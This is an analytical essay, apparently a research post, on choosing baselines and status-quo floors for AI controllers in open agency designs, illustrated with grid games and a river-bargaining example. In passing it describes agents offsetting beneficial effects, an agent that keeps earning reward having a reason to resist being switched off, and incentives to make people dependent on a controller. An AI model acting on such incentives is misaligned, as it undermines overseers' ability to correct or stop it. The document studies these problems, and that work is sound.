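Researchers who want to stop AI agents from causing side effects have had to choose baselines too. Their usual method is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the world and the baseline)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared three baselines in small grid games. They trained simple agents for 10,000 rounds and scored them from 0 (the behaviour they wanted to avoid) to 1 (the best possible behaviour).

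The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, which corresponds to the frozen status quo. In one game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departing from the starting state has a reason to remove the dish. With this baseline and either of the two penalties that measure lost or changed options in most detail, the agent removed the dish and scored 0. It scored close to 1 with either of the other baselines, and 0.8 with no penalty.

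Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reject the starting-state baseline because other people and nature keep changing the world, and the agent has an incentive to reverse those changes. A floor fixed at today's utilities creates the same incentive. For example, a shopkeeper who is losing customers to a better shop would fall below the floor through no fault of the controller, which would then have to protect the old shop or compensate its owner.

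The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. In the test of this baseline, the agent got a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty for deviating, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

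A status-quo floor gives the controller no reason to offset its good effects, because only losses violate the floor. If a vase's owner values it, keeping it intact is a gain and needs no offsetting. This is an advantage of comparing outcomes by people's utilities instead of by distance from a baseline.

The inaction baseline gets harder to use as time passes. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes can cause severe harm, because people have made decisions that depend on them. Suppose the river controller brings water to a new town in its first ten-year term. When the parties negotiate a second term, the farmers' floor is still 40, the utility they would have had if the controller had never operated. If giving them 40 requires cutting off the town's water, honouring their floor will severely harm people who moved there in good faith.

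The stepwise inaction baseline avoids such long memories. It compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, all the penalties worked well in the vase game. But whatever the agent has already set in motion becomes part of the default. Krakovna described this problem in a later post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). In its example, an agent speeds up on a straight road towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. It incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to stop. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted a related case, in which the agent is driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would mean crashing, so the agent gets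 no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

This matters for open agency designs because the controller works under a time limit, which is supposed to let people change course. When the limit arrives, the obvious status quo is whatever would happen if nobody renewed the controller, which is a stepwise baseline. Suppose the farmers let their old pumps rust during the first term and would now get only 20 if the controller stopped. A new policy that gives them 25 meets the floor, even though they had 40 before the controller existed. Dalrymple's reward function ignores everything after the time limit, so it gives the controller no incentive to make people dependent on it, but the city still has one because the farmers' weaker fallback improves the city's position in the next bargain.

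Researchers disagree about how to fix these baselines. Vika prefers to return to the inaction baseline and let the task reward discourage harmful offsetting, for instance by rewarding the agent as long as the vase stays whole. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off, and that not every task has a clear end. They regard the choice of baseline as unsolved. They add that even the plain inaction baseline can be dangerous if the agent starts out in control, as when it takes over a moving car from a human driver. The same is true of a controller that takes over a working dam.

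### "No superintelligence" in late 2026

When Dalrymple published his list in August 2023, a future without powerful AI still looked like a modest change to the present. In October 2026, many businesses use capable AI agents, and it is much less clear what "a future without powerful AI" means. It could mean switching off all the agents, keeping them at their current level, or allowing better ones up to some threshold that counts as superintelligence.

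These readings favour different people, such as a software company that relies on AI agents and a programmer who lost her job to them. If the baseline is a world without agents, the company's floor is below its current position, so a policy could take away much of its business without violating the floor. The programmer's floor is above her current position, so the controller has to restore her income or compensate her. If the baseline includes the agents that already exist, the company keeps its advantage and the programmer has no claim. Deciding what counts as powerful AI therefore shifts bargaining power between them before the solver starts.

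The "no superintelligence" baseline also may not be what happens if the bargain fails. If a coalition decides not to deploy its controller, other developers are still free to build superintelligence, so refusing leads to the race. Dalrymple's list includes a remedy, which is to limit computing power for AI effectively worldwide and enforce the limits through monitoring. If such limits were already in place, declining the controller would lead to a world without superintelligence, but otherwise none of the parties can choose that world.

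Such a floor can still be legitimate. In the comments on her post, Vika says that a baseline in side-effects research represents what happens by default, not what should happen, because it is meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. Dalrymple also wants his baseline to serve as an ethical standard. He writes in his list that designers are "ethically obligated" to propose projects as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. A floor used this way can refer to a world that people are entitled to and won't get by default. But the argument that self-interested rivals will sign up holds only if the floor is what they would actually get without a deal.

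### Why a bad status quo makes a weak floor

Suppose that without the controller there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Everyone has a utility of 0 if it happens and 100 if it doesn't, so the floor is an expected utility of 90. A controller with a 9% chance of causing or failing to prevent a catastrophe gives everyone an expected utility of 91, which meets the floor. A policy that removes the risk completely but leaves everyone slightly poorer, with a guaranteed utility of 89, doesn't meet it.

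The result depends heavily on which world sets the floor. If the risk is 10% in a race and 1% without superintelligence, then a "no superintelligence" floor is 99, and the policy with a 9% risk fails by 8 points. The race is the most convenient baseline for anyone eager to deploy. It also perversely rewards a laboratory for making the race more dangerous, because doing so lowers the standard its own controller has to meet.

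If the race really is the alternative, everyone should want to cut the risk from 10% to 9%. A higher floor could do damage. Suppose the safest available policy carries a 3% risk and the floor is 99. Then no policy qualifies, the coalition deploys nothing, and everyone faces the race's 10% risk. So a demanding floor protects people only if refusing to deploy leads to the world that the floor describes. Otherwise it is better to use the realistic floor and rely on a separate safety check to rule out a 9% risk.

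No one knows the race's risk to the nearest percentage point, either. Dalrymple's world model is a credal set, a set of probability distributions, so it can contain a range of estimates. Suppose it allows a risk of 5% to 20% for the status quo and 4% to 12% for the policy. If the solver compares the worst cases, the policy is worth 88 and the status quo 80, so the policy clears the floor. But the set may include a distribution in which the status quo has a 5% risk and the policy 12%, which puts the policy 7 points below the floor. The design requires claims about a policy to hold across the whole set, which suggests that the policy must clear the floor under every distribution. That test is much harder to pass when the status quo is uncertain, and a race between secretive developers is very uncertain.

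### A floor on average or for every draw

If the solver returns a lottery over policies, "no worse than the status quo" can apply to the lottery as a whole or to each policy in it. An ex ante floor holds on average, before the draw, while an ex post floor holds for whichever policy is drawn. The earlier results for the river used an ex post floor.

With an ex ante floor, E (gains of 55 and −2) comes back. If the solver draws E with probability *e* and D otherwise, the city's expected gain is 20 + 35*e* and the farmers' is 18 − 20*e*. The Nash product is

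(20 + 35*e*) × (18 − 20*e*) = 360 + 230*e* − 700*e*²

which is largest at *e* = 230/1400, or about 16%. Policy B drops out altogether. A lottery that draws E two times in seven and D otherwise gives the city the same expected gain as B, 30, and gives the farmers 12.3 instead of 10.

| | Ex post floor | Ex ante floor |
|---|---|---|
| Nash lottery | 7/8 D, 1/8 B | about 84% D, 16% E |
| Expected gains (city, farmers) | 21.25, 17 | 25.75, 14.7 |
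| Product of expected gains | 361.25 | 378.9 |
| Farmers' utility in their worst draw | 50 | 38 |

The ex ante floor is better for the city and worse for the farmers, who give up 2.3 points of expected gain and fall below the status quo about one time in six. A loss of 2 points is small, but the ex ante rule doesn't guarantee that losses stay small. Suppose E were worth 240 to the city and 0 to the farmers. The Nash solution would then draw E about 15% of the time and C, the farmers' favourite policy, the rest of the time. The farmers would get 52.6 on average, well above their floor of 40, but would have about a 15% chance of ruin.

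The argument for allowing this is that if the farmers' preference model, which is based on choices between gambles, is right, they would rather take this gamble than have 40 for certain. An ex post floor would then deny them a bet they want and deny the city a large gain. But this argument depends on how accurately the model values ruin, which is hard to learn from people's everyday choices. Individual farmers also can't leave the arrangement once the draw goes against them. For losses people can't recover from, the ex post floor seems much safer, and in this example the gain lost is modest when E is only mildly bad.

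davidad doesn't say which of the two floors he intends, if either. Kolly and Segerie describe a solver that works with each stakeholder's expected utility, which would fit an ex ante floor more naturally.

An ex ante floor also works only if everyone accepts the result of the draw. In the 2022 design, the solver randomizes before the stakeholders review its proposal. If the draw produces D, a city with enough votes could refuse to deploy it and keep asking for new runs until E comes up. The farmers would then get E for certain, after agreeing to only a 16% chance of it. Verifiable random numbers prevent rigging, but a majority could still reject the result. The parties would have to commit to the result before the draw, which conflicts with the purpose of reviewing the proposal afterward.

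Even an ex post floor on policies leaves some risk of falling below the status quo in a given year, because a policy's utility is an average. Suppose four years in five are wet and the fifth is a drought. Under D, the farmers get 70 in a wet year and 10 in a drought, an average of 58. Without the controller, they get 45 and 20, an average of 40. D's average is therefore well above the floor, but the farmers are worse off in every drought. A floor for each year would have to be set by comparing each drought under the controller with the same drought without it. A fixed floor of 40 wouldn't work, since the farmers get only 20 in a drought under the status quo.

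### Limiting harm instead

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formal version of this comparison. They take each way that chance could turn out and compare a person's utility under an action with their utility under a default action. If the action leaves the person worse off, the shortfall is harm, and if it leaves them better off, the surplus is benefit. They then prove that

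expected gain over the default = expected benefit − expected harm

This is true because in any single case, the gain equals either the benefit or minus the harm. For the farmers under D, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 25 = 20 and the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the expected gain is 18. An ex ante floor therefore requires only that a stakeholder's expected benefit be at least as large as their expected harm, and places no limit on the harm itself.

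Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% survive, 30 percentage points more than without treatment. Treatment 1 harms no one, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived untreated (10% of all patients) and makes up for this by saving more of those who would have died. Doctors prefer treatment 1, but a floor on expected utility can't distinguish between them.

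In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice, who expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply her return by up to 20 or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. If her utility is simply money, multiplying by 20 has an expected gain of $1,900, but it also multiplies any loss, and she has about a 16% chance of one. The trade never leaves her worse off.

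The safety specification in the ARIA thesis limits the probability of harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. The table applies it to the examples, with an illustrative limit of 1%, to show how it differs from a floor on utility. The river example assumes that E reduces the farmers' income but injures nobody. The catastrophe example uses the policy with a 9% risk, compared with 10% under the status quo.

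| Case | Gain over the status quo | Chance of counterfactual harm | Floor on expected utility | 1% limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | passes | passes |
| Treatment 2 | 30 | 10% | passes | fails |
| Policy E, for the farmers | −2 | 0 | fails | passes |
| 9% risk, all of it from dangers that existed anyway | 1 | 0 | passes | passes |
| 9% risk, independent of the existing dangers | 1 | 8.1% | passes | fails |

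The last two rows have the same risk and clear the floor by the same margin. In one case, the controller prevents a tenth of the catastrophes that would have happened and causes none. In the other, it removes the old dangers but introduces its own, so it has an 8.1% chance (0.09 × 0.9) of destroying a world that would have survived. Most people would see a very large moral difference between the two cases, and only the limit on harm reflects it.

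The limit on harm misses losses that the specification doesn't count as harm, as Policy E shows. Using people's own utilities to define harm would close this gap, but it would also introduce the problems of the preference models, which a list of agreed injuries avoids. The limit also allows small risks that bring no benefit. For example, a policy that gives a person a 0.5% chance of injury and nothing in return passes the 1% limit but fails the floor.

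A limit on the chance that anyone at all is harmed would rule out almost every national system. A one-in-a-million risk to each of 60 million people harms 60 of them on average, so it is almost certain to harm someone. The limit would have to apply to each person separately or only to very severe harms. The thesis leaves the acceptable level of risk to the social scientists and stakeholders in TA1.4.

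One compromise is to use the adjustment that Richens and colleagues propose, which subtracts λ times the harm from a person's utility, where λ measures how much worse it is to cause a loss than to fail to provide an equal benefit. A floor on this adjusted utility would require the expected benefit to be at least (1 + λ) times the expected harm. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 40 and an expected harm of 10, so it would fail if λ exceeded 3. But no finite λ is equivalent to a cap, since a large enough benefit can still outweigh any harm.

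Both approaches need a baseline. The ARIA specification uses the AI doing nothing, which works badly for a controller already running a dam or a power grid, as it did for the moving car. Richens and colleagues allow any action or policy as the baseline, and for negligent medical decisions they suggest the standard clinical policy. The equivalent for the river would be the rules the human operators followed before the controller took over.

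The harm limit is also harder to check than a floor on expected utility. Testing the floor requires only the average utility with the controller and without it, and a trial can provide both. Harm depends on what would have happened to the same person in the same circumstances, and nobody can observe both outcomes. In the medical example, a trial would show only that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% with it. Those figures are consistent with a treatment that kills nobody who would have lived without it, and with one that kills 20% of all patients, all of whom would have lived without it. Only a causal model of how the treatment works can narrow that range, so the ARIA specification can be no more reliable than the world model behind it.

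## The random dictator and stakeholders who wish others harm

The solver measures each party's gain from the disagreement point, which can differ from the floor. In the river example both were the status quo, (40, 40). Item 13 of *A list of core AI safety problems*, read with Dalrymple's later comment, separates them. The floor is the world without superintelligence, but the solver looks for the Nash bargaining solution relative to a "random dictator policy". It calculates what each party could expect from a hypothetical lottery that picks one of them to choose the policy, then looks for a deal that everyone prefers to that lottery.

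On the river, the city would choose B (70, 50) and the farmers would choose C (50, 62). A fair coin between them makes the disagreement point (60, 56). Measured from there, D gives the farmers a gain of 2 and the city nothing, so its product is zero. If the solver mixes in B with probability p, the product is

10p × (2 − 8p) = 20p − 80p²

which is largest at p = 1/8. The result is D with probability 7/8 and B with probability 1/8, the same lottery that the status quo produced.

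The two solutions match only because of the numbers in this example. Between D and B, the farmers lose 0.8 points for every point the city gains, and Nash's rule picks the point where the farmers' gain over the disagreement point is 0.8 times the city's. That happens at the same place for both disagreement points (gains of 17 and 21.25 for one, 1 and 1.25 for the other). If C gave the farmers 64 instead of 62, the status-quo solution wouldn't change, but the random-dictator solution would shift to 15/16 D and 1/16 B. The farmers' expected utility would then rise from 57 to 57.5, even though nobody deploys C.

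Dalrymple says his choice "balances fairness and Pareto-optimality". Part of its appeal is that each of n stakeholders expects at least 1/n of their largest possible gain, because they have a 1/n chance of getting their favourite policy and the other draws never take them below the floor. That gives the city at least 55 and the farmers at least 51. With eight billion stakeholders the guaranteed share is tiny, though it is the same for everyone. The draw also doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, and whoever wins it has no reason to lie about their favourite.

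### Buying off the worst draw

The guarantee depends on the dictator choosing only among policies that respect the floor, a limit that item 13 doesn't state. If the city could choose anything, it would choose E, and the disagreement point would be (72.5, 50). The Nash solution would then draw E about 38% of the time and D otherwise, and the farmers would expect 50.4 instead of 57. The city in this example has nothing against the farmers, but some stakeholders might wish others harm.

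Thomas Cederborg, who studies what would follow if developers succeeded in giving an AI the goal they intended, raised this in a comment under Dalrymple's list in April 2024. His argument has five steps:

1. Each party compares a proposed deal with what it expects from the draw.
2. Some people sincerely want others to suffer. Cederborg's example is the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell, which he says turns up across religions, continents and periods. For these people it is a moral conviction and not a bargaining tactic.
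3. A powerful AI would be extremely good at hurting people.
4. Everyone else will therefore accept a very bad deal to avoid even a small chance that one of these people wins the draw.
5. So a tiny group can dominate the bargain, and the more harm its members want to do, the more they can extract.

The objection began with a different proposal. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested that someone who doesn't know which moral theory is right imagine a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. They believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the most popular option actually wins. This belief stops a bloc with 51% of the votes from ignoring everyone else, and it makes the delegates bargain as if they faced a random dictator.

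Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, reused the parliament for coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that a superintelligence should do what people would agree on if they knew more and had considered more arguments. Cederborg applied the five steps to this version in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). His *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) explains why nobody had worried about hostility before. One person's rival moral theories rarely call for harming each other, but among billions of people some certainly want to hurt others.

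Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. He supposes that 1% of people would like to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If all the other possible dictators would choose Heaven, an ordinary person values the draw at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand the entire future, and the rest will prefer handing it over to facing the draw.

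This shows what the others would accept, but they may have to give up less under Nash's rule. Suppose there are 99 ordinary people and one fanatic, who values Hell at 1 and Heaven at 0. A third option is to surrender the future to the fanatic's projects without hurting anyone, which is worth 0 to the others and 0.5 to the fanatic. The table shows how often the rule selects this option instead of Heaven.

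| How bad Hell is (Heaven = 1) | Value of the draw to an ordinary person | Chance of surrender under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 3% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 12% |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | 100% |

With Yudkowsky's own numbers, Nash's rule is much less generous to the fanatic than he feared. But the protection weakens as Hell gets worse, because the rule measures every gain from the disagreement point. When that point is dreadful, Heaven and surrender are both enormous gains of nearly the same size. The argument therefore depends mostly on its third step, and it is hard to see what would limit the harm a superintelligence could do.

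Some fanatics might want only punishment. Suppose a lesser punishment is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good and satisfies the fanatic half as much as the worst punishment. Once the worst punishment is a million times as bad as Heaven is good, Nash's rule gives the lesser punishment probability 1.

### What the reply blocks

davidad answered Cederborg with the limit described earlier, that the dictator chooses only among improvements on a world without superintelligence. Hurting heretics leaves them worse off than in that world, so no dictator can choose it.

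This answers the argument above. If the fanatic wins the draw, the worst they can now do is leave everyone else at 0, so an ordinary person values the draw at 0.99 instead of −0.01. How bad Hell could be no longer matters, since Hell isn't on the list. Cederborg agreed that the proposal is "importantly different" from the parliamentary one.

The design has another safeguard, because the solver is given only acceptable policies. Dalrymple's safety criteria include a rule against violating the "natural boundaries" of humans, which torture would plainly violate. But in another comment, Dalrymple called manipulative advertising a weak point of the boundaries idea and asked for additional criteria against psychological harm. He also wrote that "omission of beneficial actions is not a counterfactual impact", so the rule would forbid the controller to hurt a heretic but wouldn't require it to relieve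 a heretic's suffering.

### A neighbour's veto

The reply runs into trouble with relief. Suppose there is also a village in the river valley. None of the policies affects its own water, but because of an old feud with the farmers, it loses half a point for every point they gain.

| Policy | City | Farmers | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A | 44 | 44 | 38 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 35 |
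| C | 50 | 62 | 29 |
| D | 60 | 58 | 31 |
| E | 95 | 38 | 41 |

Policies A to D now put the village below 40 and E puts the farmers below 40, so the floor leaves only the status quo. The floor stops the village from hurting the farmers, but it also lets the village block any policy that would help them.

Cederborg made the same point in his answer to Dalrymple. He imagines Gregg and Jeff, who are both committed to punishing heretics but define heresy so differently that everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them. Any outcome that improves anybody's life is then a loss to Gregg or to Jeff, so no Pareto improvements exist. This holds even if their views are not infinitely strong, as long as each prefers a world without the AI to every world in which the AI lets heretics go unpunished.

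If the set is empty, the solver has nothing to return. This is a much safer failure than Hell, and it fits Dalrymple's view that his agenda is most likely to fail because the AI system does nothing. But the world is then left with whatever would happen without the controller, which may be the race.

Dalrymple's wording leaves some room to discount wishes to harm others. In item 13, he asks for projects "as close as possible" to fair Pareto improvements, judged both by people's own lights and from "a depersonalized well-being perspective". The village's feud might count for nothing under the second standard. However, he doesn't say how to measure closeness or which standard takes priority when they conflict. A coalition of a few governments would also be less likely to include a Gregg than a bargain among billions of people, but each person's protection would then depend on how well their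 government's preference model represents them.

### Ways around the veto

**Counting only what concerns a person's own life.** Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore a preference about Steve unless it reflects concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The village's objection would then disappear, and policies A to D would again meet the status-quo floor. He believes a rule of this kind would also fix Dalrymple's proposal, though he calls it necessary but not sufficient and admits that many border cases would be decided arbitrarily.

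The rule would also discard preferences that many people consider legitimate. A victim may want her attacker to stay in prison, which the attacker is unlikely to approve. Someone who cares about equality may count a billionaire's further gains as a small loss. Applying the rule is also difficult because a preference model gives each policy only one number, which leaves out why the village dislikes D. The elicitors would have to separate the reasons when they build the model, and a villager could still hide his real reason by saying that he likes the river high where it passes his house.

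Most people who dislike each other still trade, so the village may accept compensation. Suppose the city can give it water, losing one point for each point the village gains. Among the single policies, Nash's rule then selects B, with the city giving the village water worth 17.5 points. The city and the village end up with 52.5 points each and the farmers with 50.

A village with no feud would have received 15. The extra 2.5 is a reward for hating the farmers, and a village that lost a full point for each of their gains would get 20. Rewarding hatred is bad in itself, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate their dislikes. Compensation fails when the village loses three points for each point the farmers gain, because the city would have to give up its whole gain. Cederborg stipulates that Gregg and Jeff refuse any price, and he argues that two such people in a population of billions are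 enough to make compensation fail. It is hard to say whether anyone would refuse every offer when the alternative might be a catastrophe, but under a rule that requires unanimity, one person who did could block an agreement.

Leaving the holdouts out of the bargain also has a drawback, since the floor protects only the people included in it. In another of Cederborg's examples, the only parties are Bob, who regards half of humanity as heretics, and Dave, who wants people's lives to go well overall. They can agree on a world that is much better for everyone Bob approves of and much worse for everyone else.

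**A majority in place of unanimity.** Under majority rule, D would pass in the valley by two votes to one, with the city and the farmers outvoting the village. But majority rule also removes the farmers' veto, and E would beat the status quo and every other policy by two votes to one, because the city wants the water and the village wants the farmers to lose.

Cederborg gives a starker version, in which 51% of people agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any voting rule that picks whichever option beats every other one on one will choose this outcome. In ordinary politics, a majority with such mild feelings would drop the idea because persecution risks civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI removes that risk.

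Adding up utilities instead of counting votes takes strength of feeling into account, but some methods of putting people on a common scale can let one person outweigh a great many others. One method that Cederborg examines rescales every person's utilities so that they have the same variance across the options. Suppose Bob gives 1 to a single option and 0 to all the rest. With a trillion options and the variance set to 1, his favourite ends up worth about a million points more than any other option. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the difference between a liked and a disliked option is only 2 points, so Bob outweighs about half a million such people, whatever he wants.

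Proportional vetoes, like those of Dong and colleagues, are a compromise, but a hostile person would still use theirs to block the options that help their enemies most.

### Threats

The fanatics in Cederborg's argument want to do harm, whereas a party making a threat would rather not carry it out and threatens only to get better terms. Suppose the city builds a gate that could cut the farmers' utility to 20. If the disagreement point is whatever would happen without a deal, it becomes (40, 20). A solver limited to single policies then chooses E, because the product of gains is 990 for E, 900 for B and 760 for D. The farmers end up with 38, less than they had before bargaining began, and the city never has to close the gate. If the solver can use lotteries, it draws E about 66% of the time and D otherwise, and the farmers' expected utility is 44.7 instead of the 57 they would get without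 the threat.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* traces this kind of problem to the harmless-sounding axiom that having more options should never leave a party worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. Fitting a steering wheel gives the driver a new option, but it also lets the opponent demand some swerving in return, which leaves the driver worse off. A rule that resists threats therefore has to give up this axiom.

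The post's tentative replacement requires the fallback to be a correlated equilibrium, which is a joint plan, possibly using a shared random signal, in which no party would do better by departing from its part. If closing the gate would cost the city money, the city wouldn't do it, so the threat no longer affects the calculation. The parties then split the surplus evenly. But there are usually many such equilibria, with no principled way to choose among them, and it is unclear how to extend the method beyond two parties. The method also doesn't help against sincere hostility. If a fanatic enjoys hurting heretics, hurting them is his best move, and the fallback includes it.

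A fixed status quo handles both cases because it doesn't depend on what the parties would do to each other. With the floor and the disagreement point both at (40, 40), the city's gate has no effect.

Dalrymple's random dictator brings some of the incentive back. Suppose the city draws up a variant of B that still gives the city 70 but wastes the farmers' share, leaving them at 40. This policy respects the floor, and the city could announce that it would choose it if picked as dictator. The disagreement point would then fall to (60, 51), and the farmers' expected utility under the deal would drop from 57 to 54.5. The floor therefore still lets the city threaten to withhold every benefit above it. If the disagreement point were the status quo instead, the wasteful policy would have no effect, since nobody would agree to it.

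A threat can also come before the solver runs. Setting the status quo at an earlier date makes it harder to manipulate, but it also goes out of date sooner. No baseline stops a party from threatening to leave the coalition, and this may matter more if AI systems negotiate for the stakeholders. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can make binding commitments before talks begin, such as never accepting less than half of a disputed resource. Each also reports what it will do if the talks fail, such as walking away or starting a conflict. If their final demands are incompatible, they carry out those plans. The model deliberately doesn't assume that the agents will settle on a cooperative solution such as Nash's, but the bargaining step in an open agency design does.

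The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing what the other has done. Its research agenda concentrates on safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For instance, the agents could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting. Neither side has to accept the other's idea of a fair split. However, an agent that expects failed talks to do less harm may demand more. To address this, the Center suggests that each agent join only if the other's demands are the same as they would have been without its participation.

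Another of these changes is for an agent to give its successor a surrogate goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than the original. Anyone seeking leverage then threatens the surrogate goal instead, and carrying out the threat does less real damage. This could deflect the city's gate. It would probably do nothing about the village, which gains nothing from harm to a stand-in. The work is at an early stage. The group still plans to build tests of how AI models handle such commitments, and reports that current models mostly reason poorly about them.

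## Whether the floor limits how hard the controller optimizes

The choice of disagreement point and the defences against threats affect how the parties share what the controller produces. They do not settle how far the controller may change the world when everyone is better off according to the preference models.

To see what the floor does in that case, suppose the river's controller can also choose a drastic policy, F. Under F, the controller moves the river into new channels, floods the upper valley for storage and takes over every pump and tap. The preference models give the city 640 and the farmers 540, compared with 60 and 58 under D. F might turn out very well or very badly, but it matters here because hardly any human water authority would try it.

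### A veto for everyone

The argument that the floor limits the controller's ambition is that each stakeholder can block any policy that leaves them below their floor, so adding a stakeholder can only shorten the list of policies that pass. Stakeholders also care about different things. One wants the salmon to keep running, and another has grandparents buried in the upper valley. A policy that changes a great deal will probably harm something that one of them cares about, while a policy that changes little probably won't.

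As a rough illustration, suppose each change a policy makes has an independent 5% chance of leaving some stakeholder worse off. A policy that makes three changes then has an 86% chance of meeting the floor, and one that makes a hundred has a 0.6% chance.

The designers also don't have to foresee which side effects matter. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's quantilizer paper, gives the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. In a bargain with a floor, anyone with a pension could veto the crash. Their preference models would only need to reflect that the pension had shrunk.

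*Thinking about maximization and corrigibility* offers some indirect support. It lists circumstances in which plain maximizing tends to work, including when the options aren't open-ended, as with chess moves or a list of vetted choices. If enough people hold vetoes, the solver chooses from something like a vetted list, and picking the best item on it might be harmless.

### What a veto needs

A veto removes F only if someone in the bargain cares about something F destroys, their preference model records that, and F gives them nothing that makes up for the loss. The last condition is the most likely to fail, because the floor applies to a person's total utility.

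Suppose a fishing village downstream joins the bargain. It has 40 points without the controller, but F would wipe out the salmon and leave it with 15, so the floor rules out F. Now let the city compensate the village, losing one point for every point the village gains, as in the example of the feud. The city gains 600 from F and can easily cover the 25 points the village needs to get back to 40. Under Nash's rule the city transfers 312.5 points, which leaves the city and the village each 287.5 above the status quo. With this compensation the floor no longer rules out F, and the salmon are wiped out.

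If D also left the village 25 points worse off, the city's gain of 20 would be too small to compensate the village. The floor would then block D, the modest policy, but allow the drastic one. More powerful policies produce a larger surplus, which can compensate more of the people who object. If the villagers' model is right, they prefer this deal to keeping their salmon, and it may well be good for them. But as the controller becomes more powerful, the floor does less to limit how hard it optimizes.

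Some losses can't be compensated, such as a death or the flooding of a sacred place. A veto based on such a loss holds no matter how large the surplus is. But each stakeholder with such an objection makes deadlock more likely.

The floor leaves only the status quo exactly when the status quo is already Pareto-optimal, meaning that any policy that makes someone better off makes someone else worse off. Otherwise, some policy makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and the floor allows it. Among single policies, the status quo is Pareto-optimal in both the feuding village example and Cederborg's example of Gregg and Jeff.

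If the floor only has to hold on average, a lottery over policies can meet it even when no single policy does. In the valley with the feuding village, every policy puts someone below the floor of 40. But a lottery that picks E nine times in ten and D otherwise gives the farmers and the village exactly 40 on average, and the city 91.5.

The floor can limit how hard the controller optimizes, but that limit depends on the most stubborn stakeholder in the bargain, not on a designer's choice. Adding that stakeholder could change the outcome from F to no policy.

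### The weighted sum behind the bargain

The case against the floor as a limit begins with a standard result about convex feasible sets. Every Pareto-optimal point in such a set maximizes some weighted sum of utilities over the set, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero.

For two parties, a picture is enough to prove it. Plot the city's utility along one axis and the farmers' along the other, and mark the chosen point. Every point above it and to its right would be better for both sides, so none of those points is feasible. They form a convex region, and the feasible set is convex too. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap, and this one has to pass through the chosen point. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the region of better points. Any line that doesn't slope upwards joins points with the same value of

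w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that aren't negative. The whole feasible set lies on the lower side of the line, so no feasible point has a higher value than the chosen one. With more stakeholders, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

For Nash's solution, the weights are easy to find. Write gᵢ* for party i's gain at the solution and gᵢ for its gain under any other feasible lottery. If that lottery replaces a small share t of the solution, party i's gain changes by the fraction t × (gᵢ/gᵢ* − 1). For very small t, the product of the gains changes by almost exactly the sum of these fractions. The product was already at its maximum, so the sum can't be positive, which gives

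g₁/g₁* + g₂/g₂* + … + gₙ/gₙ* ≤ n

The Nash solution scores exactly n because each of its ratios is 1. It therefore maximizes a weighted sum of gains, with each party's weight proportional to 1 divided by its gain there. B and D tied at 2 under these weights in the search for the river lottery.

The inequality also holds when the other lottery breaks the floor. As long as everyone gains something at the Nash solution, a small enough step towards any feasible lottery, even one that would ruin the farmers, keeps everyone above the floor. So with an ex ante floor, the solver picks a point that would still maximize the same weighted sum without the floor. In the river example, D and E both score 2 at the weights of the ex ante solution, although E breaks the farmers' floor. The disagreement point still helps set the exchange rate between the stakeholders, because the solver measures gains from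 it.

An ex post floor does remove policies, including E, and the solver then maximizes over the rest. Either way, the solver is a constrained maximizer. The floor limits the direction of optimization by ruling out changes that harm somebody too much, but in any direction where everybody gains, the solver goes to the edge of the feasible set. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, accordingly lists Zhong and colleagues' Nash bargaining method under "social welfare optimization".

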